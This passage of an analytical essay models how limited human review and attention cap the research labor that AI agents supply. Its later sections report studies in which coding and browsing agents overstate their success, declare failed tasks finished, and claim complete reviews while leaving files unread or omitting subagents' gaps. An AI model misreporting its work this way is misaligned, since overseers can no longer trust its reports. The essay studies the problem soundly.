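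The model has one reviewer who takes results in order of arrival. Results arrive at random times but at a steady average rate, and review times vary widely, with many short reviews and a few long ones. If every review took exactly half an hour, the waits would be half as long. Waits are longer when agents work overnight. Fifty reports waiting in the morning need 25 hours of review, so one reviewer would not finish them until the fourth day.

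If two reviewers are each 90% busy, taking results from a shared queue instead of separate ones cuts the average wait from 4.5 to 2.1 hours. But both have to know enough about every experiment to judge it, which may be unrealistic if they work on different problems.

Waiting does the most harm when an agent stops mid-task. If the agent needs an answer from someone who spends 90% of their time on half-hour reviews, a one-hour attempt can easily take more than five hours. Over half of OpenAI's successful four-to-eight-hour tasks needed an intervention, so long tasks often need someone to be available while they run.

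### Switching costs and lapses of attention

The 0.75 hours in the invented laboratory cover only instruction and checking. The next table adds five minutes for each of the other demands: choosing the task, answering one question and deciding what to do with the result. It also adds five minutes of reorientation for each of the three times the researcher turns to the agent (to start it, to answer its question and to check its work). These added times are invented, like the original numbers.

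| Human time counted | Minutes per attempt | Attempts per day | Span |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction and checking | 45 | 1,067 | 2.3 |
| Plus choosing and deciding | 55 | 873 | 2.1 |
| Plus one question | 60 | 800 | 2.0 |
| Plus three switches | 75 | 640 | 1.8 |

Small demands that nobody would think to record reduce the laboratory's capacity by 40%. Switching accounts for the largest part of the reduction, and the time it takes is uncertain. In a 1995 experiment, Robert Rogers and Stephen Monsell found that people were slower and made more errors right after switching between two simple tasks, even when they knew the switch was coming. The delay was only a fraction of a second. A researcher returning to an experiment has much more to recall, but we can't tell from Rogers and Monsell's result how many minutes that takes.

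Attention also fades when people watch for rare problems. In the 1940s, Norman Mackworth had people watch a clock hand for two hours and report its occasional double jumps. They missed more of the jumps after the first half hour. Code review differs because reviewers can work at their own pace and the material varies, but a person who has approved forty good results in a row may well read the next one less carefully.

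A researcher who delegates everything to agents may become worse at checking the agents' work over time. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) quotes Daniel Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, who wrote that he "barely look[s] at raw code anymore" and that his colleagues are losing the ability and the will to take real ownership of research done by models. It also cites randomized experiments by Shen and Tamkin in which developers learned a new programming library, and those who used AI understood it less well and were worse at reading code and finding bugs. These experiments don't show how quickly experts lose skills they already have.

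Bodkin and colleagues propose testing whether people still understand the work they approve. Independent auditors would pick a piece of research and question the people responsible for it, who would have to explain it without help from AI. If people failed to understand a quarter of the work, 17 randomly chosen audits would have a 99% chance of finding at least one failure. With four people in each 90-minute meeting, the 17 meetings would take about 100 person-hours, which is little for a laboratory of 100 researchers, even including the auditors' preparation. Researchers would spend more time on the reading they would have to do to pass.

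A researcher can always direct more agents by checking less. If the invented laboratory cut each check from 30 minutes to five, each attempt would take 20 minutes of human time. The number of agents one researcher could direct would rise to four, and the laboratory's capacity would rise to 2,400 attempts a day. Recorded productivity would rise sharply whether or not the results were still correct.

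### Review at a company that doubled its output

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied code review among 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year.

Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times the baseline. AI may not have caused all of this increase, because developers chose when to start using the tools and how much to use them. After controlling for company-wide changes, He and colleagues attribute an increase of about 1.46 times to AI. The pull requests also got larger, so developers weren't just splitting the same work into smaller pieces.

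With more active developers as well, the total number of pull requests rose to 3.1 times the baseline. The number of people reviewing them rose only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many. The company dealt with this mostly by relying on automatic review:

| Share of pull requests with | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| At least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review that includes a written comment | 39% | 21% |
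| Human approval without a comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

Because the total grew, these shares understate the change. The number of pull requests that no person reviewed rose about ninefold (3.1 × 32 / 11). The number that got a written human comment rose about 1.7-fold, only slightly more than the number of reviewers did. The median reviewer wrote comments in about three reviews a month throughout the study, while approvals without comment roughly doubled. The amount of careful review per person apparently stayed the same, and the additional work got quick approvals or no human review.

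A reviewer may read a change carefully and approve it without a comment because nothing is wrong. But it would be surprising if twice as many changes suddenly needed no comment.

People still delayed the work despite the automatic review. Pull requests labeled as written by AI took about 20% longer to get from the first human review to the merge than others by the same author in the same month, after adjusting for size. They also received slightly more human comments.

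Thinner human review did not cause an obvious drop in quality. The share of changes that developers later reversed stayed about the same, and developers were no more likely to open a bug fix than a new feature after merging AI-written code. This is evidence that some of the earlier review had added little. However, these measures would not reveal slower damage, such as code that becomes hard to maintain. Developers also reverse a change only if someone notices a problem, which is less likely with errors in research code.

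The company is also only one case, and an unusually favorable one, with unlimited budgets for AI tools and many new projects. But Bodkin and colleagues found a similar pattern in leading open-source AI projects, where people wrote fewer review comments per line as the amount of code grew. Code from automated accounts got far fewer comments per line.

### What OpenAI's and Anthropic's figures leave out

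OpenAI's mid-August 2026 figure of 3.1 agent-workdays per human workday equals about 25 agent-hours. A single agent running around the clock would log 24, so the figure doesn't mean that each researcher directed three agents at once.

Even so, the figure is too high for agents that need as much attention as those in the invented laboratory. At 0.75 human hours per agent-hour, 25 agent-hours would take almost 19 hours of a researcher's time. In an eight-hour day, OpenAI's researchers can spend at most 19 minutes on each agent-hour. The published figure could mean that their agents work longer without help, that many of the hours belong to subagents that report to other agents, or that people leave much of the output unchecked.

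Use also varies widely around the average. The median researcher used more than $600 worth of model output and processing a day at public prices, while one in ten used more than $7,000. "Researcher" includes people who build infrastructure or manage projects. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* (2026) reports that in June, the top 1% of daily users across the company regularly ran more than 60 agent-hours a day. In an eight-hour day, such a user has at most eight minutes for each agent-hour.

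OpenAI's intervention figure shows whether anyone intervened in a successful task, but not for how long, so a one-line correction counts the same as an hour of debugging. It also leaves out the time people spent on tasks that still failed. Bodkin and colleagues add that it doesn't distinguish people who understood the code from people who only reacted when something broke.

Anthropic's count of about 30,000 agents does not include the number of people who direct them. If each person directed as many agents as in the invented laboratory, almost 13,000 people would have to be working at all times. The count covers only the company's most-used internal platform, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, so the total number of agents could be higher.

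Anthropic also says that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. At this level, Claude does most of a task after a high-level request, and a person supervises, corrects its course and approves the results. In more than 90% of the work, AI at least "collaborates", which Raj describes in *AI is now building AI* as doing large chunks of work under close human direction. Subtracting the 26% leaves at least 64% of the work under close direction. Neither share measures human hours, and a person can approve work at either level without understanding it.

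The company's safety monitoring shows how little agent activity people can read. An automatic system flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further review, and people review about 50 of the most serious cases. Reading all 100,000 at five minutes each would take more than 200 people working full time. The monitoring is for dangerous behavior, so even that would not establish whether the research was correct.

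Anthropic reports that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, and that human code review has become a bottleneck. If code review took 10–15% of developers' working hours before agents, as is typical at large organizations, reviewing eight times as much code at the same speed would take 80–120% of those hours.

### Amdahl's law

Anthropic describes the review bottleneck as an example of Amdahl's law, named after the computer designer Gene Amdahl. If only part of a job gets faster, the rest limits the overall gain. With h as the share of the original time that doesn't get faster and s as the speed-up of everything else:

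overall speed-up = 1 / (h + (1 − h) / s)

Suppose a project takes a researcher 40 hours. Choosing experiments and judging results takes eight hours, and writing code and running the experiments takes 32. If agents do the coding and running ten times as fast, the project takes 8 + 3.2 = 11.2 hours, which is about 3.6 times as fast overall. Even if agents did that work instantly, the project would still take eight hours, so the overall speed-up cannot exceed 5.

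In March 2026, Anthropic polled 130 research employees, and their median estimate was that they produced about four times as much as they would have without AI. According to the formula, a fourfold gain is possible only if the work that AI doesn't speed up took at most a quarter of their time before they used AI. Anthropic thinks the true gain was somewhat smaller.

Amdahl's law treats the human part as fixed, but agents change it. The researcher now has to instruct the agents and check their work. If this adds four hours in the example, the project needs 12 hours of human time, and the limit falls from 5 to 3.3. Agents can also take over some of the judging, which raises the limit again if their judgments are good enough.

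The researcher can spend less time waiting by starting a second project while agents work on the first. But each project still needs 12 hours of the researcher's attention, so a 40-hour week allows at most 3.3 projects, however many agents the laboratory runs.

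## Organizing people and agents in layers

In the invented laboratory, each researcher can direct only 2.3 agents, because every attempt takes 0.75 hours of human time. Companies have long dealt with a similar shortage of managers' time by adding layers, so that most employees handle ordinary problems themselves and managers see only the difficult ones. A laboratory could organize its agents the same way, but only if the difficult problems reach a person.

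### Managing by exception

*Hierarchies and the organization of knowledge in production* (Garicano, 2000) explains why such layers make sense when it is hard to find out who can solve a given problem. In its model, production workers learn to solve the most common problems and pass the rest up to specialists.

Suppose each worker meets one problem per unit of time and solves a share F of them alone. The remaining share, 1 − F, goes to a manager, who spends time h on each problem received. With n workers, the manager spends n × h × (1 − F) on their problems and is fully busy when this equals 1:

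n = 1 / (h × (1 − F))

If h is 0.1 and workers solve 70% of problems alone, the manager's span is 33 workers. If the workers become more capable and solve 85% alone, they pass up half as many problems and the span doubles to 67. The span also doubles if faster communication halves the time the manager spends on each problem.

An added layer of managers spreads the top manager's knowledge over more workers. Suppose middle managers solve two thirds of the problems they receive, so only 10% of all problems reach the top. The top manager can then serve 100 workers instead of 33. Those workers pass up 30 problems per unit of time, which keeps three middle managers busy. The organization now needs four managers for 100 workers, or one for every 25 instead of one for every 33. The hardest problems also take longer because two managers handle them. But if the middle managers are AI agents, they use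 no human time.

### AI as worker or problem solver

In 2006 Garicano and Esteban Rossi-Hansberg extended the model to people with different levels of knowledge, to study how these organizations affect pay inequality. *Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy* (Ide and Talamàs, 2023) adds AI agents to this kind of model. The agents all have the same knowledge. Computing power is plentiful, so human time limits how many agents can work with people. Ide and Talamàs call AI autonomous if it can either do the work itself or help others with hard problems, and non-autonomous if it can only help.

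If autonomous AI has about as much knowledge as human workers, it takes over routine work, and some of those workers become problem solvers. The most knowledgeable people gain because they can direct many cheap workers. The least knowledgeable lose unless the AI is good enough, because they compete with it and the best problem solvers now spend their time on problems the AI can't solve. If the AI has as much knowledge as human problem solvers, some of those people move back to routine work. The most knowledgeable then gain from having capable AI workers, and the least knowledgeable gain from cheap help. People with exactly as much knowledge as the AI always lose.

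Non-autonomous AI helps the least knowledgeable most, because it gives them advice without competing for their work. The most knowledgeable do worse than they would with autonomous AI, which could do routine work for them. Total output is also lower than with autonomous AI.

A laboratory whose agents run experiments is closest to the case with autonomous AI workers and human problem solvers, where supporting more agents does not make a person more productive. If each problem passed to a researcher takes a tenth of the researcher's time (h = 0.1) and agents solve 70% of problems alone (F = 0.7), a researcher who can solve every problem supports 33 agents. The agents solve 23 of their 33 problems alone, so the researcher adds 10 solutions. If better agents solve 90% alone, the researcher can support 100 of them but still adds only 10 solutions. Such a researcher always adds 1/h solutions, the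 number of problems a person has time for. A researcher who can solve only 95% of problems adds 8.3 solutions when agents solve 70% alone and 5 when they solve 90%.

### A fixed stock of judgment

Fourie (2026), in *AI and the Research Team*, models a laboratory whose leader has a fixed stock of judgment and attention. The leader divides that attention among projects, while human team members and AI do the execution, such as writing code and running experiments. If C is the leader's judgment and X the total amount of execution,

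output = C^(1 − β) × X^β

where β is between 0 and 1. With β = 0.6, Fourie's benchmark value, doubling the execution raises output by only 52%, because each part of it gets half as much of the leader's attention.

As AI takes over more tasks, execution becomes cheaper and the laboratory does more of it. This creates work for people on the tasks AI can't do yet, but each unit of execution needs fewer people. Fourie proves that team size can change direction at most once, from rising to falling. The table shows a case where β is 0.6, AI costs a tenth as much per task as a person, and AI can eventually do everything except the leader's job. All values are relative to a laboratory without AI.

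| Share of tasks AI does | Execution | Team members besides the leader | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 50% | 4.5 | 2.2 | 2.5 |
| 93% | 93 | 6.5 | 15 |
| 99% | 255 | 2.5 | 28 |
| 100% | 316 | 0 | 32 |

The team is largest when AI does about 93% of the tasks. If people will always have to do more than about 7% of them, the team keeps growing as AI takes on more.

Fourie uses METR's 50% time horizons to turn the model into a forecast. For a field where AI can do all the execution, the median date of the peak is early 2027 if laboratories adopt AI as soon as it can do a task, and mid-2028 if adoption and publication take time. If adoption levels off between 80% and 100%, the peak occurs in only half of the simulations. These dates are probably too early, since agents succeed less often at real research than METR's horizons suggest.

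There is little evidence to test the model so far. Fourie followed the preprints of 2,279 lead researchers and found no detectable effect of AI on the number of authors through 2025. Coding agents spread among researchers only around the end of that year, so this result neither supports nor refutes the model.

In the last row of the table, a leader with 316 times as much execution gets only 32 times the output. Even that figure is optimistic, because the model sets no minimum on the human attention each attempt gets. In the invented laboratory, an attempt that gets less than 0.75 hours of human time lacks proper instructions or a proper check.

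### When agents do not know they have failed

Garicano's formula assumes that workers know when they are stuck. If a worker doesn't ask for help, the manager can assume that the work is right. An agent that can't tell it has failed won't ask, so the manager has to check every output. If each check takes time v, the span becomes

n = 1 / (v + h × (1 − F))

With v = 0.1, the manager's span falls from 33 to 7.7. The next table shows how much this depends on the workers' ability.

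| Share solved alone | Span if workers recognize their failures | Span if every output needs a check |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 20 | 6.7 |
| 70% | 33 | 7.7 |
| 90% | 100 | 9.1 |
| 99% | 1,000 | 9.9 |

If someone still has to check everything, making agents more capable barely increases the number of agents one person can supervise. Even if agents never failed, that number would still be 10 unless people knew they could stop checking.

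An agent that can recognize its own failures therefore supplies more research labor, even if it fails just as often. In the invented laboratory, researchers spend 0.25 hours instructing each attempt and 0.5 hours checking it, which limits them to 1,067 attempts and 747 correct results a day. If agents reliably flagged the 30% of attempts that failed, and researchers checked only those, each attempt would take an average of 0.4 hours of human time. The laboratory could then handle 2,000 attempts a day and get 1,400 correct results. Raising the success rate from 70% to 100% while people still checked everything would produce only 1,067 correct results a day.

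A manager's span can also appear to widen when agents don't flag all their failures. Suppose they flag 60% of them, and the manager trusts the rest of their work. The manager now receives 18 problems per 100 tasks instead of 30, and the span rises from 33 to 56. But 12 of every 100 tasks end with a wrong result that nobody notices.

### How well agents judge their own success

*Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested three models on 100 difficult software tasks. After each attempt, a separate agent running the same model examined the solution and estimated the chance that it was correct. Other agents estimated the chance of success before the attempt, from the task and the existing code alone. The last two columns of the table give the chance that a successful attempt received a higher estimate than a failed one. Random guessing would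 give 0.5.

| Model | Actual success rate | Average estimate after the attempt | Separation after | Separation before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 73% | 0.58 | 0.62 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 77% | 0.51 | 0.53 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 61% | 0.55 | 0.64 |

The overconfidence is large, but a laboratory that knew about it could lower the estimates. The poor separation is a bigger problem. Estimates are well calibrated if they match how often the agent succeeds, and *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) points out that calibrated estimates can still be useless. If an agent in the invented laboratory gave every attempt a 70% chance, its estimates would be perfectly calibrated but wouldn't help researchers choose which results to check.

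Suppose the estimates for correct and wrong results follow bell curves of equal width. With a separation of 0.58, researchers who wanted to catch 90% of the wrong results would also have to read about 84% of the correct ones. With a separation of 0.9, that share would fall to about 30%.

Estimates made before the attempt separated successes from failures slightly better than estimates from an agent examining the solution. This held for all three models, although with only 100 tasks the differences could be chance. Kaddour and colleagues suspect that a plausible-looking solution makes the examining agent too confident. When this agent was told to look for bugs, it gave estimates of 70% or more to 45% of failed solutions, down from 72%. But the instruction lowered GPT-5.2-Codex's estimates for right and wrong solutions by about the same amount, so it did not help tell them apart.

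Other studies also find that agents are overconfident but can partly recognize hard tasks. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025), every model overestimated its success on 1,140 short programming tasks, but most did better than chance at predicting which tasks they would solve. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) concludes that agents' stated confidence is useful for ranking attempts but not as a probability. Tools can make overconfidence worse, and *The Confidence Dichotomy* (2026) found that agents with web search became systematically overconfident.

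Training can improve the estimates. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) rewarded agents in a simulated environment for confidence that matched the eventual outcome. The average gap between confidence and success fell from 0.42 to below 0.12. From the first step, the trained agents could recognize which tasks they would fail, but they were worse at telling a good attempt from a bad one at the same task. A laboratory could therefore rely on the agents' confidence more when deciding which tasks to give to people than when choosing among repeated attempts.

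### What agents report about their work

Most researchers see a report in which the agent describes what it did, rather than a numerical estimate. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, checked 435 such reports from real software work against the agents' records and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37% of them. An unsupported claim does not always mean the task failed, but in a separate set of cases, the most common kind overstated the agent's success.

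When users challenged a false or unsupported claim and the agent admitted the mistake, sorting it out took 4.3 more user messages on average and 12.7 minutes of the agent's time. Those minutes do not include the time users spent reading and thinking between messages, so users could have spent much longer on the problem.

Agents also often declare failed tasks finished. *Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions* (2026) made web tasks harder and tested agents on them. Four agents declared nearly every run finished, although 54–85% of those runs had failed. Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 were more cautious and declared only about 65% of their runs finished, but 55% and 58% of those had still failed.

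A second party that can check the result may make agents' reports more honest. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) analyzed simulated customer service by eight families of models. When agents failed at airline or retail tasks, they claimed success 45–48% of the time. When they failed at telecom tasks, where a simulated customer could also check whether the problem was gone, they claimed success only 3% of the time. The telecom tasks differ in other ways too, and Advani cautions that establishing the cause would require more such environments.

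### AI managers

A laboratory could put AI managers between its researchers and the agents that do the work. Each manager would divide a task among agents, check their results and pass only the unsolved problems to a person. If the manager recognized every failure and solved half of them, a person would receive 15 problems per 100 tasks. With h = 0.1, that person could direct 67 agents, compared with 7.7 if they checked every output themselves.

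In Ide and Talamàs's model, AI never fills both the worker and problem-solver layers, because an AI problem solver can solve only the problems that an AI worker can already solve. This follows from their assumptions that all AI agents have the same knowledge and that one party's knowledge can differ from another's only in amount. *The Turing Valley* (2024) drops the second assumption. Each problem has two dimensions, and one party may be stronger in the first while the other is stronger in the second. A hierarchy can then be worthwhile even if neither party knows more overall, because together they can solve problems that neither could solve alone. The same reasoning applies to two different AI models, so a manager that runs a different model from its workers could add knowledge that they lack.

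AI managers can also help by noticing failures that their workers missed, even if they know no more than the workers do. In Ide and Talamàs's model, this ability has no value because workers always know when they are stuck.

Current models vary greatly in how well they notice failures. Advani had five models judge whether customer-service agents had completed their tasks. The judges treated confident closing messages as evidence of success, so none scored above 0.65 in any version of the test at distinguishing real successes from falsely claimed ones. A simple statistical program based on which words and phrases appeared scored 0.83.

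Yang and colleagues had much better results with a newer model, GPT-6 Astra. Their system compares each claim in a report with the agent's records, looking for the kinds of false claims they had found earlier. It scored 93% on a measure that counts both missed and wrongly flagged reports. The same model scored about 80% when just asked to find unfaithful claims. But checking a report against the records is easier than judging the work, because an agent can accurately describe a badly designed experiment.

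Adding agents does not by itself make failures visible to people. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on reviewing sets of files. In 68% of runs, the agents left at least one file entirely unread, and in 80% of those runs they either claimed the review was complete or did not mention the gap. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58% of the defects planted in the files, while agents that opened every file missed 32%.

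Smyth and colleagues then compared how six of the models performed when they had to use subagents and when they could not. Subagents generally increased the share of reviews that covered every file. But when a review with subagents was still incomplete, the final report left this out 83–100% of the time, depending on the model. The scenarios were deliberately demanding, so the rates may be lower in ordinary work. Smyth and colleagues also cite Anthropic's acknowledgment that Claude Opus 5 can pass on subagents' claims without verifying them.

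Dividing research work among agents has had mixed results. In Kirgis and colleagues' tests, the main agents caught every result that a subagent misreported. But one system that Meng and colleagues audited wrote code and papers in separate stages, and most of the papers didn't match the code. Neither study compared systems with different numbers of layers, so they don't show how many more agents a researcher could oversee by using AI managers.

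Even a small rate of missed errors can make a project fail often when a manager combines many results. Suppose an AI manager divides a project into ten tasks, and a researcher spends 1.5 hours instructing the manager and checking the combined result. Directing the ten tasks separately would take the researcher 7.5 hours, with one attempt at each, so the manager lets the researcher handle five times as much work. But if 5% of the results the manager accepts are wrong, and the project needs all ten to be right, it will fail about 40% of the time (1 − 0.95¹⁰).

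If the researcher's check catches those failures, the manager still saves time, because repeating the whole project until it succeeds would take 2.5 human hours on average, compared with 10.7 for completing the ten tasks separately with retries. If the check doesn't catch them, the laboratory will believe a wrong result from two projects in five. Errors don't compound when the ten tasks are independent, because one wrong result doesn't affect the other nine.

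The researcher's goal can also get lost when a manager agent delegates the work. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a new training schedule is better than the old one after equal tuning, but the manager tells its subagents to find settings where the new schedule does better. Even if the subagents do this and report it honestly, and the manager carefully checks their work against its own instructions, the result wouldn't answer the researcher's question. Giving every subagent the researcher's original wording would make the mistake easier to notice, but someone would still have to compare the final result with the original question.

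## Converting AI instances into effective researchers

Before any discounts, the hypothetical laboratory's 1,000 agents do 4,000 researcher-days of work each day. The table subtracts the discounts one at a time.

| Step | Calculation | Researcher-days left |
|---|---|---|
| Face value | 8,000 attempts × 4 hours / 8 | 4,000 |
| Failed attempts | 4,000 × 0.7 | 2,800 |
| Limited human attention | 800 / 0.75 = 1,067 attempts; 1,067 × 0.7 × 4 / 8 | 373 |
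| Undetected errors | 64 errors × 8 hours / 8 = 64; 373 − 64 | 309 |

The last step assumes that a fifth of the 320 daily failures pass the check and that each of these 64 wrong results later wastes eight hours of research.

The inputs are invented, so 309 is not an estimate for any real company. The useful result is the ranking of the discounts. Limited attention removes the most labor by far, followed by failed attempts and then undetected errors. The amount each discount removes depends on the order in which they are applied. If attention were applied first, 533 researcher-days would remain, and failures would then remove 160 instead of 1,200, but the ranking and the final result would be the same. Attention will usually rank first in a laboratory with far more agents than its people have time to direct. Undetected errors could move up if even a few of them led to expensive training runs.

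The 309 researcher-days are the laboratory's entire output, because its 100 researchers now spend all their time on instruction and checking. Without agents, they would produce 100 researcher-days. The agents therefore add 209, so each agent is worth about a fifth of a researcher.

Even this total may be too high, because the last step subtracts eight hours of research for each wrong result and treats human and agent hours as interchangeable. If researchers have to spend those eight hours themselves, they lose time they could have used to direct agents, and each hour of directing agents yields 3.7 hours of research in this laboratory. Each attempt would then take an average of 1.23 hours of human time instead of 0.75, and the total would fall to 228.

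### What would change the result

The next table changes one input at a time.

| Change | Before undetected errors | After undetected errors |
|---|---|---|
| None | 373 | 309 |
| Twice as many agents | 373 | 309 |
| Success probability of 0.9 | 480 | 459 |
| Half the human time per attempt | 747 | 619 |
| Eight-hour tasks with the same human time per attempt | 523 | 414 |
| Success probability of 0.4 | 213 | 85 |

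Doubling the number of agents raises the face value to 8,000 researcher-days but does not increase output. Better agents increase output, but halving the human time per attempt increases it more. Hiring another 100 researchers would have the same effect as halving that time.

The row for eight-hour tasks is calculated with a constant hazard rate, so success falls from 70% to 49%. The laboratory still gains, because each hour of human attention covers twice as much work. If the longer tasks also took twice as much human time, the result before accounting for undetected errors would be 261, and the laboratory would do better with four-hour tasks.

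If agents succeeded with probability 0.4, roughly OpenAI's rate on such tasks, the laboratory would produce about twice as much as its researchers could alone, before subtracting the losses from undetected errors. After subtracting them, it would produce 85 researcher-days of work, less than the 100 its researchers could produce without agents. Researchers who noticed this would presumably delegate only the tasks that suit agents, but they might not notice, because most of the loss comes from errors they missed.

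Human attention stops limiting output when each attempt needs only six minutes of it, since 800 hours divided by 8,000 attempts is 0.1 hours. The laboratory would then get 2,800 researcher-days before subtracting the time lost to undetected errors, and more agents would again mean more output. The net gain depends on how the laboratory gets to six minutes. If researchers stopped checking, all 2,400 failures would pass. At eight hours each, the laboratory would lose 2,400 researcher-days and have 400 left, only slightly more than it had at the start.

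Smaller cuts in checking can be worthwhile. If the laboratory halved its human time per attempt by checking less, it would still benefit as long as no more than about two thirds of failures passed the checks. This again assumes that a wrong result wastes only eight hours.

### Multipliers and caps

Someone building a model of AI progress can include a discount in two ways. One is to multiply AI labor by a number below 1:

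effective AI labor = discount × face value of the agents' work

A multiplier, such as the 0.7 that reduces 4,000 researcher-days to 2,800, makes each agent worth less, but twice as many agents still do twice as much work, so in a forecast it only causes a delay. In *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, Li estimates the growth in the capacity to run agents from chip sales and performance data. If the number of agents at a laboratory grew at that rate, the growth would make up for a multiplier of 0.7 in less than three months and a multiplier of 0.1 in about a year and a half.

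The other way is to treat human attention as a separate input that AI labor needs. Economists call two inputs complementary when having more of one makes the other more valuable and neither can easily replace the other. A simple example is the harmonic mean of AI labor A and human labor H, in equal shares:

output = 2 / (1/A + 1/H)

When AI labor (A) and human labor (H) are both 1, output is 1. With 100 times the AI labor, output is 2 / (0.01 + 1) = 1.98, and no amount of AI labor can raise it above 2 while human labor stays at 1.

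The table compares the harmonic mean with two other ways of combining inputs. All values are relative to a laboratory with one unit of each input.

| Combination | 100 times the AI labor | The same, with a multiplier of 0.1 on AI labor | 100 times the AI labor and twice the human labor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary average | 50.5 | 5.5 | 51 |
| Geometric mean | 10 | 3.2 | 14.1 |
| Harmonic mean | 1.98 | 1.82 | 3.92 |

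If AI can fully replace people, as the ordinary average assumes, the multiplier on AI labor matters a great deal and the number of people hardly matters. Under the harmonic mean, the reverse is true. Whether agents can fully replace people may therefore be a more important question for modelers than whether agents succeed 50% or 70% of the time.

The invented laboratory has a stricter cap than the harmonic mean, because extra agents add nothing. Fourie's model of a research team, a weighted geometric mean, is less restrictive.

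We don't know which of these is closest to real AI research. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) describes an inconclusive attempt by Whitfill and Wu to measure how well labor can replace computing power for experiments. Nobody seems to have made a similar estimate for agents and the people who direct them.

Hiring can raise the limit that human attention places on agents' research labor. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that staff at leading AI companies grew two- to threefold a year. If the number of agents grows 4.6-fold a year, the number per employee grows by a factor of 1.5 to 2.3, so employees have less time for each agent even at companies that hire quickly. This comparison is rough, because not all employees are researchers and most agents work for customers.

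Other inputs, such as chips for experiments, can also limit research. Some research also has to be done in sequence. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* lists a July 2026 report arguing that limits on parallel work could delay a technological singularity even after AI has automated R&D.

### Counts of digital workers

In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated that a company like OpenAI had the hardware for about 7 million "digital workers", with a 90% interval from 400,000 to around 300 million. It divided the number of tokens GPT-5 processed a day, estimated at about 19 trillion, by the number a person would need for a day's work.

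Epoch estimated how many tokens equal a day of human work in two ways. The first uses the speed at which people think, around 380 words a minute. That comes to about 240,000 tokens in an eight-hour day and gives the equivalent of 80 million workers. The second uses the 100,000 to 1 million tokens that GPT-5 typically needed for a task that takes a person an hour, which gives 2.4 to 24 million workers. Epoch's median estimate, which combines the two approaches, is 7 million. An older method, which divides computing power by an estimate of what the human brain uses, gives only about 100,000.

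Epoch limits the estimate to "the tasks that AIs are able to perform today" and says that OpenAI could not do the jobs of 7 million people. This caveat covers tasks that agents cannot do at all, but the calculation has no term for how often agents fail at the other tasks, for checking their work, or for the people who instruct them.

For most digital workers this may not matter much, since customers direct them and check their output. But Epoch also considers what would happen if companies put them all to work on AI research. It estimated the total staff of the leading AI companies at around 10,000. If they all did nothing but direct agents, at 0.75 hours for each four-hour task, they could handle about 107,000 attempts a day. At face value, that amounts to 53,000 digital workers, less than 1% of the 7 million.

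A year later, *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* (Li and Bye, 2026) looked at the chips that manufacturers could produce from 2025 through 2027. If they ran the most capable current models nonstop, those chips could supply as many working hours as 140 to 700 million full-time employees. Because a week has 168 hours and a full-time employee works about 40, that equals roughly 33 to 167 million agents. Cheaper models would allow billions of agents.

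Li and Bye say that these comparisons "count working hours alone" and that the quality of agents' work varies. Their figures are therefore agent-hours converted into full-time employees. If each agent-hour took 0.75 hours of human time, as in the invented laboratory, even the low estimate would require 105 million people working full time on instruction and checking, more than the roughly 100 million knowledge workers Li and Bye estimate there are in the United States. Agents could supply anywhere near this much useful labor only if they needed far less human attention.

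The summary asks whether there will be enough demand for so many agents, but treats this as a question about revenue. Human attention could also limit demand, since a company has little reason to pay for agents that nobody has time to direct.

Epoch AI does not treat these counts as numbers of researchers. Its article *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 9 October 2026) is subtitled "Not yet, but it will claim otherwise".

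### Models of automated AI research

Forecasting models must specify how the agents' work affects the pace of research. Tom Davidson's 2023 model, published at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, divides research on AI software and hardware into many tasks. According to AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), it forecasts how much more effective compute (computing power adjusted for better algorithms) it takes to go from automating 20% of the tasks to automating all of them. The share of automated tasks, the compute for running AI and the compute for experiments determine the research input.

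Human attention can limit progress in such a model because people still have to do the tasks that AI has not taken over. But once AI takes over a task, the model counts AI's work on it as labor. If someone still has to check that work, a modeler would need to add checking as a separate human task. Otherwise, the model would count the original task as automated even if checking it took a researcher half an hour each time.

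AI 2027, a scenario from April 2025, used a milestone called the superhuman coder, an AI that could match a company with 30 copies of each of its coders, all as good as its best one and working 30 times as fast. This definition already accounts for failures and errors, since an AI whose output needed constant repair would not be that productive. But it is hard to decide when an AI meets it. One of the scenario's methods extrapolated METR's time horizons, which include failed attempts but not the time people spend instructing the AI and checking its work. Epoch AI objects that METR's tasks also leave out much of what researchers do, such as coordinating five projects at once without a clear criterion for success.

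The AI Futures Model, the successor to AI 2027's forecasts, still extrapolates time horizons to estimate when AI could replace a company's whole coding staff. After that point, progress depends mainly on compute for experiments and on "research taste", the ability to choose directions and to select and interpret experiments. Much of the work that occupies the invented laboratory's researchers falls under research taste, but the model includes only how well they do it. It does not include the hours they have available, so it would miss the problem of a human researcher who has excellent taste but no time to read 50 waiting reports.

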